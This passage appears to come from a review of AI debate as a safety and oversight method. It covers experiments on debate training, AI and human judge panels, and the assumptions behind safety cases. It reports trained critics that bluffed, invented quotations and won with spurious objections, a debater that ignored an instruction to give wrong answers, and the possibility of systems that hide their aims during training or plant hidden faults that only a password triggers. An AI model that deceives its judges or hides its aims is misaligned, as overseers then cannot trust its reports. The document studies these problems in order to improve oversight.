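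Telling Bob to be honest made little difference. Even when his instructions asked him to confirm correct solutions, he learned to object to nearly everything because he was rewarded for winning. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob bluffed often and invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply partly compensated for the weaker judge, although she also became more aggressive.

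Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They suggest the results differ because Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, so Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning. The two experiments also used different models and problems, so this explanation is uncertain.

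Wells and colleagues' result also shows that a model's answers can improve while its judge gets worse. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants a better model, but someone who needs to know whether a particular answer is right can't rely on the judge's verdict.

The difference in ability between Alice and the judge was also modest in the Google DeepMind experiment. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and Alice started slightly below that rate before exceeding it. The method might fail if the judge were much weaker, or if the questions had no definite answers.

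### Whether a jury helps

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury might reduce this risk.

AI judges may share too many errors for a majority vote to be much more accurate than a single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on judging whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 percent of the time. If three judges that accurate made independent errors, their majority would be right about 97 percent of the time. The best jury of three was right only 89.61 percent of the time, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

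Carro and colleagues found that discussion could make a panel of AI judges worse when all the judges were copies of the same model. In panels of seven copies, judges who were in the minority but right gave up their answer 16.5 percent of the time, while those who were in the minority and wrong adopted the right answer only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of seven varied judges, these rates were 11.1 and 27.8 percent, so judges in the minority were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. The varied judges differed in both underlying model and assigned personality, so it's unclear which kind of variety helped.

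People also share weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) put human judges in debates where one side exploited a known bias, and 121 of 196 judges chose that side. Noticing a bias didn't obviously protect them, since 8 of the 13 judges whose written reasons alluded to one still chose the side exploiting the bias. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies in the debaters' stories chose that side in only two of eight cases. These two groups are very small, but the results fit the earlier finding that judges do better when they test an objection than when they weigh up the speakers.

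A panel of reviewers may be more useful if its members check different things than if they all judge the same argument. If one reviewer runs the code, another reads the original data and a third looks for missing evidence, a single persuasive trick is less likely to fool all three.

### What a safety case assumes about its judge

Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched a safety case in which debate training makes a system honest. According to Elasky and colleagues, it depends on debate supplying a trustworthy reward, and on further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. In plain terms, these come to roughly the following:

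- The judge's verdicts reward honest answers, including after the debaters have learned her weaknesses.
- Training has continued until the debaters play well enough for honesty to be the winning strategy (convergence).
- The system has tried a wide enough range of behaviour for the rewards to shape it (exploration). Training can't discourage a tactic that the system never uses until after its release.
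- A dishonest debater can't win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

The assumption about the judge has the most evidence, but only for tasks with definite answers. Debate kept the judge's verdicts useful in the mathematics experiment, and a critic helped in three of Elasky and colleagues' five pairings. They propose asking before deployment whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge will check what the critic says. Developers would have to ask both questions again during training, since a judge who checks ordinary objections may stop checking once a critic has learned to sound convincing.

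To check whether training had converged, Kenton and colleagues had Alice and Bob play against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. They found little consistent improvement after about 40 percent of training. But Bob may have settled on a mediocre strategy. When the researchers trained him with the correct answers, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, so he had an ability that debate hadn't brought out. He was much slower to learn to convince the judge of the truth, even when they rewarded him for it.

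The evidence on exploration is weaker. Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, and training soon led her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They call this a relatively mild test. The experiment didn't include a system with a lasting aim of its own, which might avoid showing that aim during training.

The support for relying on a judge's verdict when arguments are obfuscated is mostly theoretical. The protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues protects the judge on average, but an honest debater is sure of winning only with an argument that still holds despite small errors. The mathematics problems were probably too short to show how often arguments in real research would meet that condition.

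A reviewer also has to assess the research that a safety case cites, and AI systems may have done much of it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a new agent is *scheming*, meaning that it secretly pursues aims its developers wouldn't approve of. Experts may disagree about this even after someone has broken the larger question into smaller ones.

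It also warns against treating research results as independent when they are not. Suppose five studies each have a 10 percent chance of missing a serious danger. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but may be close to 1 in 10 if they all rely on the same flawed method. A judge could read every study carefully, accept each for good reasons, and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

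### How much a verdict can bear

The judge's reasoning matters less when she can rely on a test that the persuader doesn't control. A small program can check that every step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. The judge then only has to decide whether the proven statement is the one she cares about.

Checking code is less certain because tests cover only some inputs. Random tests, like random checks of the bridge's welds, are good at finding common faults, but they will almost never find a fault that only a secret password triggers.

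When a claim cites a source, the judge can read it, but she may not know what the persuader left out. A long research argument adds many steps that need expert judgement, and a value judgement has no agreed answer to test it against. In these cases a verdict can still support a reversible decision, particularly if it comes from several people who checked different things. No experiment has measured how far people can rely on each kind of verdict, so the last column of the table is a rough assessment based on the evidence above.

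| Kind of claim | Check available | What can still go wrong | Weight a verdict can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable code | Run it on many inputs that its author couldn't predict | Rare or hidden faults, or training against similar tests | High for ordinary behaviour, low for the absence of deliberate sabotage |
| Formal proof | Have a trusted program check every step | The formal statement may not mean what the judge thinks | Very high for the statement itself |
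| Sourced factual claim | Read the source and search for contrary evidence | Selective quotation, or several sources that copy one another | Moderate, and higher if someone independent chose the sources |
| Long research argument | Repeat key experiments and let capable critics attack individual steps | Errors that the studies have in common, or a flaw nobody can find | Low alone, but enough to justify more tests or a limited trial |
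| Value judgement | Hear separate advocates and compare the views of different people | Shared prejudice, with no later event to expose it | Enough for a reversible choice, too little for a permanent one |
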